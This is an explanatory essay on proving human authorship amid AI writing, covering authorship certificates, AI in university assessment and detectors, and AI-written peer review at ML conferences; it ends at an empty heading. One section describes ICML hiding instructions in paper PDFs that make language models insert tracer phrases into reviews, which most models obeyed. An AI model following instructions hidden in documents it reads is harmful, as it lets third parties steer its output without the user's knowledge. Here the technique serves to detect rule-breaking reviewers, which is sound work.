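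C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification urges software makers to let creators choose whether to include certain information. This protects writers who do not want to reveal their location or legal name, but it also makes it harder to infer anything from information missing from a record.

Certificates of human authorship depend on the author's promise. For the *Human Authored Certification* run by the Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, authors declare that a person wrote the text of their book. They may use AI for minor purposes such as checking spelling. Certification is free for members and costs non-members $10 per title. More than 3,000 authors had certified 5,000 titles by March 2026, according to Literary Hub's *The Authors Guild is allowing more writers to certify their books*.

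Publishers Weekly's *Authors Guild Rolls Out Human Authored Certification Program* (2025) reported that, at launch, the scheme's rules also allowed AI for brainstorming and research. A novelist could have asked a chatbot for plot ideas, written every sentence alone and honestly used the label, because it is a claim about who wrote the words and covers only part of the thinking. The label still has some value. The Authors Guild controls it as a certification mark and says it will act against misuse, so an author who uses it falsely risks more than one who makes no claim.

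### Identity and personhood checks

The Authors Guild also requires non-members who certify a book to prove their identity through an outside company, Veriff. These authors have to trust Veriff with their identity documents, and anyone without suitable documents may be unable to take part.

*Test Security in Remote Testing Age* (2024) describes using typing patterns to check whether the same person wrote two test essays. That could expose a hired substitute, but not a student who retypes an AI draft, because the typing patterns would still be her own.

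A personhood check tests whether a human is present but doesn't identify them. One example is the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, though Wang and colleagues note that AI agents can now solve some of them. Even a perfect personhood or identity check would establish only that the person was present. It would stop someone from submitting a thousand reviews under invented names, but not from using a chatbot to write one review under their own.

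### Explaining the work

A live conversation gives the most direct evidence of understanding. An assessor can ask why the writer chose one argument over another, or what would change if a key assumption were false. This works no matter how the person entered the text, and Condrey suggests an oral defence for students who cannot or do not want to have their typing recorded.

A recorded explanation is weaker evidence because AI can write the script. One teacher at the computing workshop reported that students had used AI to script their videos, and the author videos at STOC could be scripted the same way. Answers to unexpected follow-up questions are harder to script, as long as the assessor can be confident that nobody is feeding them to the speaker.

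Even a good conversation about a text doesn't prove who wrote it, because it only shows what the person understands now. The student with the phone could study her AI essay until she could defend it. That might satisfy a teacher who wanted to know whether she understood the topic, but not one who wanted to know whether she could build an argument from nothing. Conversations also take a lot of staff time and can disadvantage people who stammer, are very anxious or are speaking a second language.

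### Who should have to prove it?

The main objection to this evidence is that it makes honest people prove their innocence. *You Will Be Accused of Using AI* (Illingworth, 2026) advises writers to keep an audit trail and points to Jerry Falade, who said that nobody had asked him anything before his agents withdrew his novel. Writers who follow this advice will keep records for accusations that may never come, and those who finished a book years ago can't go back and record how they wrote it.

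Treating a missing record as evidence of guilt would be especially unfair. Suppose that 95% of honest students and 80% of those who used AI can produce convincing drafts. At the university with 20 AI-written essays in 1,000, 49 honest students and 4 who used AI would have no convincing drafts to show. A missing record would make AI use about four times as likely as before, but 92% of the students without one would be innocent.

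Supporters reply that honest writers already face accusations, and that a record of their writing process gives them a better defense than a denial. Grammarly, which sells writing software, says that its Authorship tool protects students when a detector wrongly accuses them. Mills, who teaches writing, considers tracking fairer and more transparent than statistical detection. In *How to Save the Take-Home Essay by Making the Writing Process Visible*, Gortmaker (2026) values a visual record of the writing process because it provides a starting point for conversations about AI and writing, which a detector's score does not.

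This reply is convincing when the record is optional and students have another way to answer an accusation. In a 2025 pilot, the University of Florida (2025) encouraged students to use Authorship but gave no marks for it, and put a privacy notice in the syllabus. Condrey argues that students should not lose marks for declining. But a voluntary record can become compulsory in practice, because once most students submit one, a student who does not will stand out, much as a worker without a degree does in Spence's model.

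Writers have mixed feelings about these systems. Zhu and colleagues asked 30 people to write in their system and 30 others to read its certificates. Readers rated the fairness and trustworthiness of the evidence at 4.36 out of 5 on average. Writers answered different questions, about accountability, proof of authorship and anxiety. Their ratings averaged 3.73, and some were uneasy about being recorded in such detail. Zhu and colleagues warn against using certificates as a shortcut to discipline, and say that institutions need clear rules on consent, access, data retention and appeals.

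## What has happened to grades, exams and degrees?

A degree tells employers, licensing bodies and other universities that its holder reached a certain standard. Much of the evidence for that comes from work that nobody watched the student do, such as essays, problem sets, programming assignments and projects. Supervised exams used to provide a check on this work, but when the pandemic closed campuses in 2020, students began taking exams at home. In *A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (2024), Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues explain that many universities kept home exams afterwards, partly because they are cheaper to run and suit students who find it hard to come to campus. So when ChatGPT arrived, students were doing an unusually large share of their assessed work unsupervised.

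### The University of Reading study

In the summer of 2023, Scarfe and colleagues tested the exams at their own university, the University of Reading in England. The university set up accounts for 33 invented psychology students, and the researchers used them to make 63 submissions to at-home exams in five modules. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, wrote all the answers, and the researchers barely changed its wording. The markers did not know about the study.

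Markers flagged four of the 63 AI-written submissions as suspicious and mentioned AI in only two of those cases. The other 94% passed unnoticed and earned grades averaging about half a degree class higher than those of real students. Only 16% of the real submissions beat the median AI grade in their module. The one exception was a final-year module, where the AI essays scored towards the bottom of the range, but there were only three of them.

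These results come from markers who had no detector and had known about ChatGPT for only a few months. People who often use language models can recognise unedited AI articles quite reliably, so markers today might catch more. But students can edit a model's output, and models have improved so much since GPT-4 that its weak final-year essays offer little reassurance. The study also cannot show how many students cheated, and some of the student answers used for comparison may have come from ChatGPT too.

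### How students use AI

Almost all British undergraduates now use AI for assessed work, but most do not hand in text that a model wrote. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) reports a December 2025 poll of 1,054 full-time students for the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank. Of these, 94% said they had used generative AI to prepare assessed work, most often to explain a concept (61%) or summarise an article (49%). A quarter said they had included AI-generated text after editing it, and 12% said they had included it directly, up from 3% in 2024. These two groups may overlap, and some courses allow students to include AI-generated text.

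Turnitin (2026) gives a higher estimate. The company announced that since October 2025 its detector had judged about 15% of submitted essays to be more than 80% AI-written, up from 3% in April 2023. It updated the detector in between, so better detection may explain part of the rise. Even so, it would be surprising for 15% of essays to be mostly AI-written if only 12% of students had ever pasted in AI text. Students may under-report their use of AI or think of lightly edited AI text as their own.

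### Coursework and supervised marks

If students learn from their coursework, those who do well on it should usually do well in a supervised exam on the same material. This relationship has weakened in a large programming course at Purdue University in Indiana. *Argus* (Racovan, May and colleagues, 2026) describes software that searches the saved versions of students' code for techniques the course had not taught and for large blocks that appeared suddenly. Three staff members then reviewed the students with the highest scores and found enough evidence to pursue a misconduct case against 267 of the 584 students who had taken the first exam in spring 2026 (46%).

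The flagged students averaged 62% in supervised exams and the others 74%. Students with one flagged assignment averaged 69%, while those with eight or more averaged 54%. Racovan and colleagues also ran the software on work from earlier years, and it flagged very little from 2020 and 2022, which suggests that it does not often mistake ordinary student code for AI code. But the exam results cannot show whether AI use kept students from learning or whether already struggling students used AI more. Either way, the homework marks would make the flagged students look more able than they were.

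Data from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, give better evidence about learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems that the student must solve by moving objects on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. A similar but smaller gap appeared in unsupervised placement tests but not in supervised ones, so students had not simply become faster at word problems.

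Supervised students' odds of answering word problems correctly also fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If 70% of students had previously answered a question correctly, a fall of this size would reduce the share to about 64%. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 44%, and it compares types of question rather than students known to have used AI. In unsupervised tests, the odds of a correct answer rose by 85%. A change in teaching seems unlikely to explain why students improved at word problems only in unsupervised tests.

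The most public dispute was at Brown University in Rhode Island. In spring 2026 the economist Roberto Serrano gave 86 students a closed-book midterm to take at home, and they averaged 96 out of 100. He then announced that the final would be supervised. Twenty-seven students dropped the course or missed the final, and the remaining 59 averaged 49. Serrano concluded that at least 50 students had used AI on the midterm.

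Topaz and Bahl (2026), in *What exam scores can and cannot prove about unauthorized AI assistance*, tested whether a harder final, exam nerves and similar causes could explain the scores. In their simulations of classes affected in these ways, students' midterm and final scores still had a correlation of roughly 0.4 to 0.7, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The actual correlation was 0.06, so a student's midterm score barely predicted their final score. Widespread AI use would explain this, but so would a final that tested very different knowledge from the midterm. The scores also cannot identify any particular student who cheated. The exam papers provided better evidence, because many contained the same convoluted proof that ChatGPT produced when Serrano gave it the question.

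### Do grades still predict ability?

In *Artificial Intelligence and Grade Inflation*, Chirikov (2026) analysed more than 500,000 grades from 319 courses at a large Texas university between 2018 and 2025. He estimated that after ChatGPT's release, the share of A grades rose by 13 percentage points more in courses made up entirely of writing and coding tasks than in courses with none. The average grade rose by 0.12 more on a four-point scale. The effect was larger where homework counted for more of the grade. If AI had simply helped students learn, grades should also have risen in courses that relied on exams.

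*Generative AI's Impact on Student Achievement and Implications for Worker Productivity*, a study in Israel by Hausman, Rigbi and Weisburd, also found that grades rose in courses where students could use AI, especially among weaker students. The gap in grades between strong and weak students narrowed, which makes grades less informative for employers.

A third study found no clear effect of AI on grades. In *Generative AI Availability, Grades, and Student Satisfaction at a Large University*, Zumel Dumlao, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared courses at a large public university in the American Midwest by how much of the grade came from unsupervised work in 2019. The estimated effect was close to zero if the pandemic's influence had worn off by 2023, and small but positive if it had persisted. The researchers could rule out an average effect of more than 0.11 grade points, less than half the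 step from B− to B. Pre-university test scores also predicted students' grades about as well as before ChatGPT.

Zumel Dumlao and colleagues argue that the three studies disagree more about how to interpret the effects than about their size. The average effects are small, perhaps partly because instructors at the Midwestern university had been moving back towards supervised work since the pandemic. However, that university's archive of course outlines lacked some of its largest programmes, including computer science, where AI can do much of the homework.

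Average grades are also a limited measure of how AI has affected degrees. They can stay the same while some students earn grades for work they could not do alone. The link between grades and earlier test scores makes it unlikely that AI has completely changed how students rank, but those scores measure what students could do before they enrolled. A bright student who had a chatbot do the work for a statistics course might still get the A that their test scores predicted. Grades are probably still some evidence of general ability, but an A in a course that relies on unsupervised coding or writing is weaker evidence that the student can code or write.

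### Students accused of using AI

Australian Catholic University recorded nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI, according to internal documents that Bergin (2025) describes in *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat*. The university called these figures substantially overstated. It said it had dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and that about half of the confirmed breaches involved AI.

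One of the accused was Madeleine, a final-year nursing student. The university took six months to clear her, and meanwhile her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this is partly why she missed out on a graduate job. A paramedic student learned that Turnitin had marked 84% of his essay as AI-written. When he asked for more evidence, the university sent him the same essay without the highlighting. Staff had also asked accused students for their notes and internet search histories, a practice the university says it has ended.

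The university also said it immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's AI report was the only evidence. Bergin saw emails and documents suggesting that the university had regularly relied on the report alone. Both accounts could be true if the university opened cases based only on the report and dismissed them later, but students would still have had to go through an investigation.

A dismissed case does not show that the student was innocent, because the university may just have lacked proof. At Washington State University, 33% of the AI cases that went before a hearing board between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because instructors had submitted a detector's result without other evidence.

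Hearings can also be too brief to settle much. The University of Melbourne's student union, UMSU, describes a student whose hearing lasted about five minutes. The student was asked only whether there was any reason their writing might look AI-generated, and the university dropped the case a week later.

### Universities that have dropped detectors

Washington State University cancelled Turnitin's AI detector in February 2026 but kept its plagiarism checker. In a memo from the provost's office, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*, Davis (2026) calculated that a 1% false positive rate on the 148,547 pieces of work checked in autumn 2024 would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. The true number at that rate would be somewhat lower, because AI must have written some of the work. Davis also objected that students could not see the detector's report before their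 instructor did. He named six other universities that had banned the tool, including Berkeley, Indiana and Michigan State.

Some staff opposed Washington State University's decision to cancel Turnitin's AI detector in the middle of a semester. In comments to the Faculty Senate (*Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use*), they pointed out that some courses cannot easily replace writing with in-person assessment.

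Australian Catholic University abandoned Turnitin's AI detector in March 2025 after finding it ineffective. Curtin University, also in Australia, disabled the detector from January 2026 and advises staff not to ban AI in unsupervised work, on the grounds that they cannot reliably detect its use. This advice underestimates how reliably unedited AI text can be detected, but it is right about AI ideas that students put in their own words.

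Other universities have moved away from Turnitin partly or wholly for reasons other than accuracy. Arcadia University, in Pennsylvania, let its contract for the detector lapse in June 2026 because new terms allowed Turnitin to use student papers to develop AI products. The University of Southampton will stop using Turnitin altogether after the 2026–27 academic year over similar proposals, according to Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students' work to train AI* (2026). Turnitin denies the accusation. In Canada, Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) cites budget, privacy and fairness, as well as doubts about how well the software works.

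Many institutions still pay for AI detection. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* refers to the university's own detector and warns students against free ones. California State University's campuses together spent an extra $163,000 on Turnitin's AI detector in 2025, according to Local News Matters.

### Supervised written exams

A supervised exam avoids most arguments about detectors, because someone watches the student work. Topaz and Bahl note that Princeton scheduled 49 take-home finals in spring 2026, down from 168 a year earlier.

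Supervision itself can be cheap. If an invigilator earns $25 an hour and watches 30 students for three hours, the cost is $2.50 per student. Rooms and marking cost extra, as do separate arrangements for disabled students. University Affairs' *Reconsidering the value of exams in the age of AI* reports that these arrangements are increasing at many universities.

The ALEKS results are good evidence that supervision stops most students from using AI. Supervision also lowered marks before ChatGPT existed. Topaz and Bahl cite a 2020 study of two online courses in which average scores were 14 and 19 percentage points lower when students took the exams under webcam supervision. The stress of being recorded may explain some of that difference.

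Supervised exams cannot test everything that coursework does. In three hours without sources, a student cannot find and evaluate research literature, redraft a long argument or build a working product. A university that based all its marks on supervised exams could be more confident that students' recall and quick reasoning were their own, but it would have little evidence of the skills a dissertation requires.

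Professional bodies face less of this problem because many already relied on timed exams. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), a global body based in Britain, introduced remote exams during the pandemic. Since March 2026 it has held its scheduled exams in test centres, except in countries without them. Its chief executive said that safeguards for online exams could no longer keep up with cheating (Scottish Financial News, *ACCA abandons remote exams as AI cheating outpaces safeguards*).

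Limiting remote exams need not affect what ACCA tests, but candidates may have to pay for travel. ACCA's *FAQs on the limited availability of remote exams* says that most students already used centres, which operate in more than 90 countries, and that disabled candidates can get support there. It gives no figures on cheating. Comparing pass rates before and after the change, for candidates who used to sit exams at home, would give some idea of how much cheating went undetected in remote exams.

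### Oral exams

Teachers can test work done at home by asking students to explain it in an oral exam. Ipeirotis and Rizakos, who taught a course on managing AI products at New York University, noticed that many students could not justify decisions in their own well-written projects. As they describe in *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), they replaced the final exam with a spoken one run by an AI. The AI asked each student about their project and then about a case from the course. Three language models marked the transcript separately, read one another's assessments and revised their marks.

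Ipeirotis and Rizakos estimated that using two human examiners at $25 an hour for 36 students would have cost $750, or about $21 per student. The AI marking cost less than a dollar per student, and a $99 monthly subscription covered the voice software. Without the subscription allowance, a 30-minute exam would cost about $3.40. The instructor also needs four to eight hours to write a new exam.

In the first group of students, the three models gave identical marks on 29% of the items before reading one another's assessments and on 74% afterwards. Even when all three agree, the mark could be wrong. ai@cam's *AI in university assessment*, on a University of Cambridge project, reports that AI marks for long written answers matched the degree class in only 35% to 63% of cases. Spoken exams may be easier to mark, but before relying on the AI's marks, a university should compare them with those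 of human examiners.

Washington Square News (2026) reports that in a survey after the oral exam, 70% of students said it tested their understanding better, but 83% found it more stressful and only 13% preferred it to a written exam. The course had no comparison group, so nobody knows whether its marks predict students' abilities better than marks for written work did. An oral exam also cannot show whether a student can write a clear report. If students take it at home, they may get help from another AI. The New York students had to record themselves on a webcam. The University of Sydney's *Town Hall April 2025* (2025) described a case in which AI transcribed and assisted in an online oral exam.

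### Sydney's secure and open assessments

*The Sydney Assessment Framework* divides the University of Sydney's assessments into two "lanes", secure and open. Secure assessments take place in person under supervision, so examiners can control the use of AI and may allow or forbid it. In open assessments, students learn to work with AI, and staff may not restrict it. A ban that staff cannot enforce would mainly penalise the students who obeyed it.

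According to the University of Sydney's *Frequently asked questions about the two-lane approach to assessment*, secure assessments work mainly at the level of the whole degree. Not every course therefore needs to be fully secure, and the cost depends on how many secure assessments a degree includes. Ten supervised exams at $2.50 and two oral exams with human examiners at $21 would cost about $67 per student, excluding rooms and the marking of written papers.

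This arrangement keeps projects and essays in the degree, but they can no longer certify what a student can do alone. *The off-ramp*, by themindfile, argues that only secure assessments will then count as evidence for the degree, which would undo progress towards including disabled students. Extra exams and adjustments could reduce the harm, but adding in-person checks to existing coursework increases everyone's workload. Inside Higher Ed (2025) reports that 68% of British students now work part-time during term and quotes a law professor who warns of over-assessment.

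The framework was finishing its first semester in late October 2025, too soon to show whether Sydney's degrees had become better evidence of ability. Australia's higher education regulator, TEQSA, has reviewed how universities are responding to AI. *Australia needs clearer rules on when students can use AI* (2026) reports that TEQSA would take a more regulatory approach from 2026. Regulation would push universities to secure at least some assessments, but could also encourage them to favour exams that are easy to audit over exams that test more.

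### Should universities assess work done with AI?

Graduates will use AI at work, so a degree that tests only unaided work leaves out a useful skill. In Stephenson and Armstrong's survey, 68% of students considered AI skills essential, but only 48% thought their teachers were helping them develop these skills. An assessment could give students an AI-written market analysis and ask them to find its errors, or set a project too large to finish without AI. Danny Liu, an educational technology professor at Sydney, told Bergin that universities should check whether students are learning rather than whether they are cheating.

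But people often need a skill to judge whether an AI has used it well. A nurse who cannot calculate a dose may not notice that a model's figure is ten times too high. Practice with AI does not always build such skills. Rismanchian and colleagues cite an experiment with about 1,000 students in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved performance in mathematics practice by 48% but lowered scores on later exams taken without AI by 17%. Zumel Dumlao and colleagues note that AI tutors designed to guide students through problems have had better results.

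Some courses combine the two approaches. *Ensuring Computer Science Learning in the AI Era* (2026) describes a course where students could use AI on programming assignments but then took written quizzes about them in person. Quiz scores were not meaningfully related to how much students said they had used AI. Students may have studied the AI's code more carefully because they expected a quiz. However, the course relied on students' own reports of their AI use, and the result differs sharply from Purdue's.

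Assessing work done with AI can also reward students for having better tools. Stephenson and Armstrong found that 59% of students from professional, managerial and other better-off households used AI to generate text, compared with 51% of those from households where the main earner did manual work or was unemployed. They recommend that universities give every student the AI tools an assessment requires.

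## What has AI writing done to peer review?

Journals and conferences decide what to publish by asking other researchers to assess it. These reviewers are usually unpaid, and the authors do not learn their names. An editor, or at a large conference an area chair, weighs their reports and recommends a decision. Reviewing a paper properly takes hours, while a language model can produce a plausible report in a minute. The best evidence on how many reviewers use one to write their reports comes from machine-learning conferences, which handle tens of thousands of papers a year.

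### AI-written reviews at ICLR

ICLR publishes its reviews, so anyone can run them through a detector. In November 2025, a researcher offered a bounty for a systematic check after authors complained about reviews that looked machine-written. The detector Pangram classified 15,899 reviews as entirely AI-written, according to *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025). *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei et al., 2026) used the same labels and gives the total as 75,800 reviews of 19,490 papers. More than half of the reviews showed at least some AI editing.

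The result needs checking because Pangram sells the detector and Emi's post urges conferences to adopt AI detection. Emi ran the program on ICLR's 2022 reviews, and it classified none as fully AI-written and about 1 in 10,000 as heavily AI-edited. Even a 1% false positive rate would account for fewer than 800 of the 15,899 reviews, so false positives cannot explain the total.

The 2022 reviews contained no AI editing, so they are less useful for deciding where polishing ends and AI writing begins. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 50,156 reviews in which detectors often classified human reviews as AI-written when a model had only polished them. Some of the 15,899 reviews may therefore contain a researcher's own judgment, reworded by a model.

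Reviews with more AI text were longer and gave higher scores. Emi concluded that reviewers were outsourcing their judgment to AI, since using it only to polish the writing shouldn't change the scores. That is plausible, but reviewers short of time might be both more lenient and more likely to use AI.

ICLR's rules already required reviewers to disclose any use of a language model and to take responsibility for its output. On 19 November, the day after Emi's post, ICLR announced that reviewers who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own submissions rejected. It would use detectors only to decide which reviews to examine. ICLR later explained that it had run two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both detectors had flagged as entirely AI-written. The area chairs treated a flag as one possible sign of low quality, like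 extreme brevity. Reviewers who repeatedly write low-quality reviews will be removed from the reviewing pool.

This approach avoids punishing a reviewer for sound criticism in AI-written prose. But a fluent AI review with reasonable-looking points would probably pass, and the area chair might count it as another researcher's opinion.

The practice extends beyond computer science. The newsletter Scalene reports that Pangram found some AI text in nearly 40% of recent reviews at the management journal Organization Science.

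### Hidden instructions at ICML

In 2026 ICML tried to enforce a strict policy that banned reviewers from using language models, alongside a looser one that allowed help with understanding papers and polishing prose. Authors could insist on the strict policy for their own paper, but any of them who also reviewed then had to be willing to follow it. Authors insisted on it for 29% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16% preferred the strict policy, 34% preferred the looser one and half would accept either. Agarwal and colleagues, who include the conference's chairs, wrote that nobody who strongly preferred the looser policy had to follow the strict one.

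To catch violations, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's PDF for language models to include two particular phrases in the review. They drew the phrases for each paper at random from a dictionary of 170,000. A reviewer who gave the PDF to a model and pasted its answer into the review form would usually paste the phrases too. Software searched the reviews for the phrases, and a person checked every match in case the reviewer had noticed the instruction and was reporting it.

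The search found 795 reviews by 506 reviewers. ICML deleted those reviews and removed 51 people from the reviewer pool because they had used a model in more than half of their reviews. It also rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the reviewers. The organisers calculated a probability of 0.0001 that they had wrongly flagged even one review under the strict policy.

That probability is so low because the organisers choose the phrases at random. Rao, Kumar and colleagues (2025) designed the method this way in *Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* so that a person's writing style could not cause false flags, as it can with a detector. If a human review happens to contain ten of the 170,000 phrases, the chance that both phrases drawn for that paper are among the ten is (10 ÷ 170,000)², or about 1 in 290 million. Across the roughly 53,000 reviews under the strict policy, the chance of even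 one false match would be about 1 in 5,500. If people had written all 53,000 reviews, a detector with a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 would wrongly flag about five.

The 795 reviews are a minimum, because the test catches only people who give a model the marked PDF and leave both phrases in its answer. The method was public for almost the whole review period, so a careful reviewer could remove the instruction. Models sometimes ignored it, although most followed it more than 80% of the time in ICML's tests. Rao and colleagues had found that one kind of mark, an invented citation, appeared in 98.6% of AI reviews and that over 94% of marked reviews kept their mark after another model paraphrased them. But a person who notices an odd phrase while rewriting the review can delete it.

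Kim and colleagues ran an anonymous survey after the conference and checked samples of reviews with Pangram. The Pangram figures below are for reviewers whom the organisers had randomly assigned to a policy.

| Measure | Strict policy | Looser policy |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews containing both hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% |
| Surveyed reviewers who admitted a prohibited use | 22.5% | 36.5% |
| Sampled reviews that Pangram did not class as human-written | 52% | 65% |

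ICML caught 506 reviewers, about 5% of those under the strict policy. The survey excluded them, and 22.5% of the strict-policy reviewers who answered admitted using a model. If those who answered were typical, ICML caught roughly one violator in six. They may not have been, since the survey was voluntary and over-represented reviewers with awards for good work. Pangram's figure is higher still, but it includes texts with mixed authorship, and some reviewers may have used grammar tools that the policy allowed.

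The looser policy was hard to follow for a different reason. About 15% of reviewers under it admitted asking a model for a paper's strengths or weaknesses, which the rules forbade. Another 41% had asked a model to check technical correctness, which the rules did not mention. Reviewers who thought they might have broken the rules often blamed their workload or uncertainty about what was allowed.

ICML also tested whether the choice of policy affected decisions. Among papers whose authors would accept either policy, the organisers randomly switched 1,686 to the strict one and left 15,191 under the looser one. They accepted 27.0% of papers under the strict policy and 26.5% under the looser one, with average scores of 3.31 and 3.32 out of 6. Reviews under the looser policy were about 7% longer.

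Because so many reviewers broke the rules, these results compare policies rather than reviews with and without AI. Still, Pangram classed 59% of sampled reviews of the switched papers as human-written, against 37% for the others, so the policy probably changed how about one in five reviews were written. If AI use had raised the scores in those reviews by much more than a quarter of a point on average, the experiment should have detected it. The higher scores in ICLR's AI-written reviews may therefore be partly due to which reviewers used AI and which papers they reviewed. The experiment is weaker evidence about reviews written entirely by a model.

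### Who should bear the penalty?

The evidence against the 506 reviewers was strong, but many of the people whose papers were rejected as a result had broken no rule. ICML requires qualified authors to review in return for having their own work considered. When the author reviewing on behalf of a submission broke the strict policy, ICML rejected that submission. A doctoral student could lose a publication because of how a senior colleague had written a review of someone else's paper.

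ICML had warned reviewers that they could lose their own submissions for violations, and it had few other effective penalties. Removing people from the reviewer pool relieves them of unpaid work, which some would welcome. Losing a paper is a harsher penalty, and it gives co-authors who know the rule a reason to remind one another of it.

However, the penalty varied with things unrelated to the offence. A single flagged review was enough to trigger it, and some of the 398 reviewers lost more than one paper. The other 108 flagged reviewers lost none this way because they were not reviewing on behalf of an active submission. Some respondents to Kim and colleagues' survey proposed banning offenders from submitting for several years. A ban would also affect future collaborators, but they could choose whether to leave the offender off the paper. A ban would be fairer, although a conference would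 need to enforce it for its full length.

### Are AI reviews any good?

If AI reviews are as good as human ones, an author might not care who wrote them.

AAAI, another large AI conference, tested official AI reviews in 2025. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of 22,977 papers received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. The system examined each paper in five stages, from its story to its significance. It could run code and search the web, and it criticised and revised its own draft. The reviews contained no scores. Generating all of them took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered with free credits.

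Authors and committee members sent in 5,834 survey responses, rating reviews on nine criteria from −2 to 2. They preferred the AI reviews on six. The largest leads were for finding technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points nobody had considered (0.61). But they thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, make technical errors of their own and offer unhelpful suggestions. Overall, 54% found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Respondents chose whether to answer and knew which reviews came from AI, so their attitudes to AI may have influenced the ratings.

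Biswas and colleagues also tested what the system could catch by having a model insert 783 flaws into published papers. The full system found 64% of the flaws, while the same model found 43% when given a single prompt. A reviewer who pastes a paper into a chatbot is doing something closer to the single prompt.

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares AI reviews with unusually good human ones. It uses 124 papers and their 134 human reviews from a Harvard service that pays experts well to comment on drafts before journal submission. Of 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review's quality as high or very high. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, once with the human reviewers' guidelines and no tools, and once with a custom prompt and web access. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 compared the AI and human reviews, and former journal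 editors judged a sample. The AI reviews were better by wide margins on every criterion. They contained no invented sources, and their rate of incorrect claims was about a third of that in the human reviews.

Smaller comparisons have produced mixed results. King and Worthington cite a study of 119 articles in the medical journal BMJ Open, in which human reviewers made more detailed and varied substantive points than ChatGPT. They also cite a study of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, in which two editors who did not know which reviews were AI-written rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

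The bioinformatician Heng Li, one of the critics, cites Lemberger and colleagues in *Is AI review better than human review?* (Li, 2026). They found that authors rated human reviews higher than AI reviews on everything except clarity and politeness. Li objects that an AI judge may share an AI reviewer's idea of a good review, and that King and Worthington's editors had not read the papers as closely as an author or reviewer would. He also notes that AAAI's authors did not have to answer the AI reviews point by point, as journal authors must. Li once saw an AI produce more than 30 bullet points on a paper he was reviewing, and he imagined the authors' despair at having to answer them all.

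King and Worthington anticipated part of the first objection. They used a judge model from a different company, tested the effect of rewriting the human reviews in the AI's style, and checked reviewers' claims against the manuscripts. These steps help rule out a preference for AI prose, but two models could still misjudge what matters in a paper in the same way. Li's conclusion that authors and reviewers generally prefer human reviews fits Lemberger and colleagues' results better than AAAI's, where authors favoured the AI reviews even more than committee members did. His point about workload is stronger, since a longer list of valid comments may still waste an author's time. King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not measure whether the AI's advice improved the papers.

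In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 45 scientists assessed individual criticisms in reviews of papers from Nature and related journals. According to the project's page at Carnegie Mellon University, GPT-5.2 matched or beat the top-rated human reviewer on 48.6% of papers. There is now good evidence that a carefully built AI system can match many human reviewers at finding errors. The evidence that it can judge importance is weaker, and in AAAI's written feedback, the most common complaint about the AI reviews was poor judgment of novelty and significance.

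### Independent judgments

Editors ask several people to review a paper because each may notice something the others miss. Suppose a human reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting a serious flaw and an AI has a 60% chance. Three people reviewing independently will catch it 87.5% of the time. Three copies of the AI that notice the same things will catch it only 60% of the time, even though each copy is better than any one of the people. Two people and one AI will catch it 90% of the time, which is a good argument for adding an AI review, as AAAI did.

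AI reviewers overlap with each other much more than human reviewers do. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports that when scientists compared two criticisms of the same paper by different models, the criticisms made the same point 20.9% of the time, compared with 3.4% for two human reviewers. Asking models from several companies therefore does not provide as much variety as a human panel.

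Baumann and colleagues found similar repetition across papers. They had AI systems review 60 ICLR submissions, and the phrase "how does the method handle" appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of them. The most frequent phrases in the human reviews appeared for fewer than 1% of papers. They also tested whether a change of style could raise the AI's scores by having a model rewrite papers without human oversight, and scores rose by an average of 0.45 points. If many reviewers relied on the same few models, authors could learn to write for those models.

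Agreement with human scores is a poor test of a reviewer's independence. *Style over Substance?* (2026) compared reviewers' scores for 504 ICLR papers with the average of the other human scores. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.882 and a human reviewer 0.835. But because individual human scores vary so much, a reviewer who gave every paper a middling score could also stay close to the average. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) found that, on 300 ICLR papers, three models used a narrower range of scores than people did. None reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers accepted as posters and the more select group chosen for talks.

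Baumann and colleagues report that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than scores in AI-written reviews, with an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.71. This is weak evidence that the human scores were more accurate, since the area chairs could see those scores when they decided.

AI reviews damage independence most when they are undisclosed, because an editor who doesn't know about them can't allow for their overlap. ICLR papers had about four reviews each. If the 21% of reviews that Pangram judged fully AI-written were spread at random, about one paper in five would have had at least two. An area chair who saw the same criticism in two of them might take it for independent confirmation.

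The economist Alex Imas, whom Emi quotes, adds that a conference that trusts AI judgment can generate the reviews itself. AAAI did that for less than a dollar per paper and told everyone which review was the AI's. A researcher who secretly submits a chatbot's review deprives the conference of a human opinion and gives it something it could have generated more cheaply itself.

### Accountability and consent

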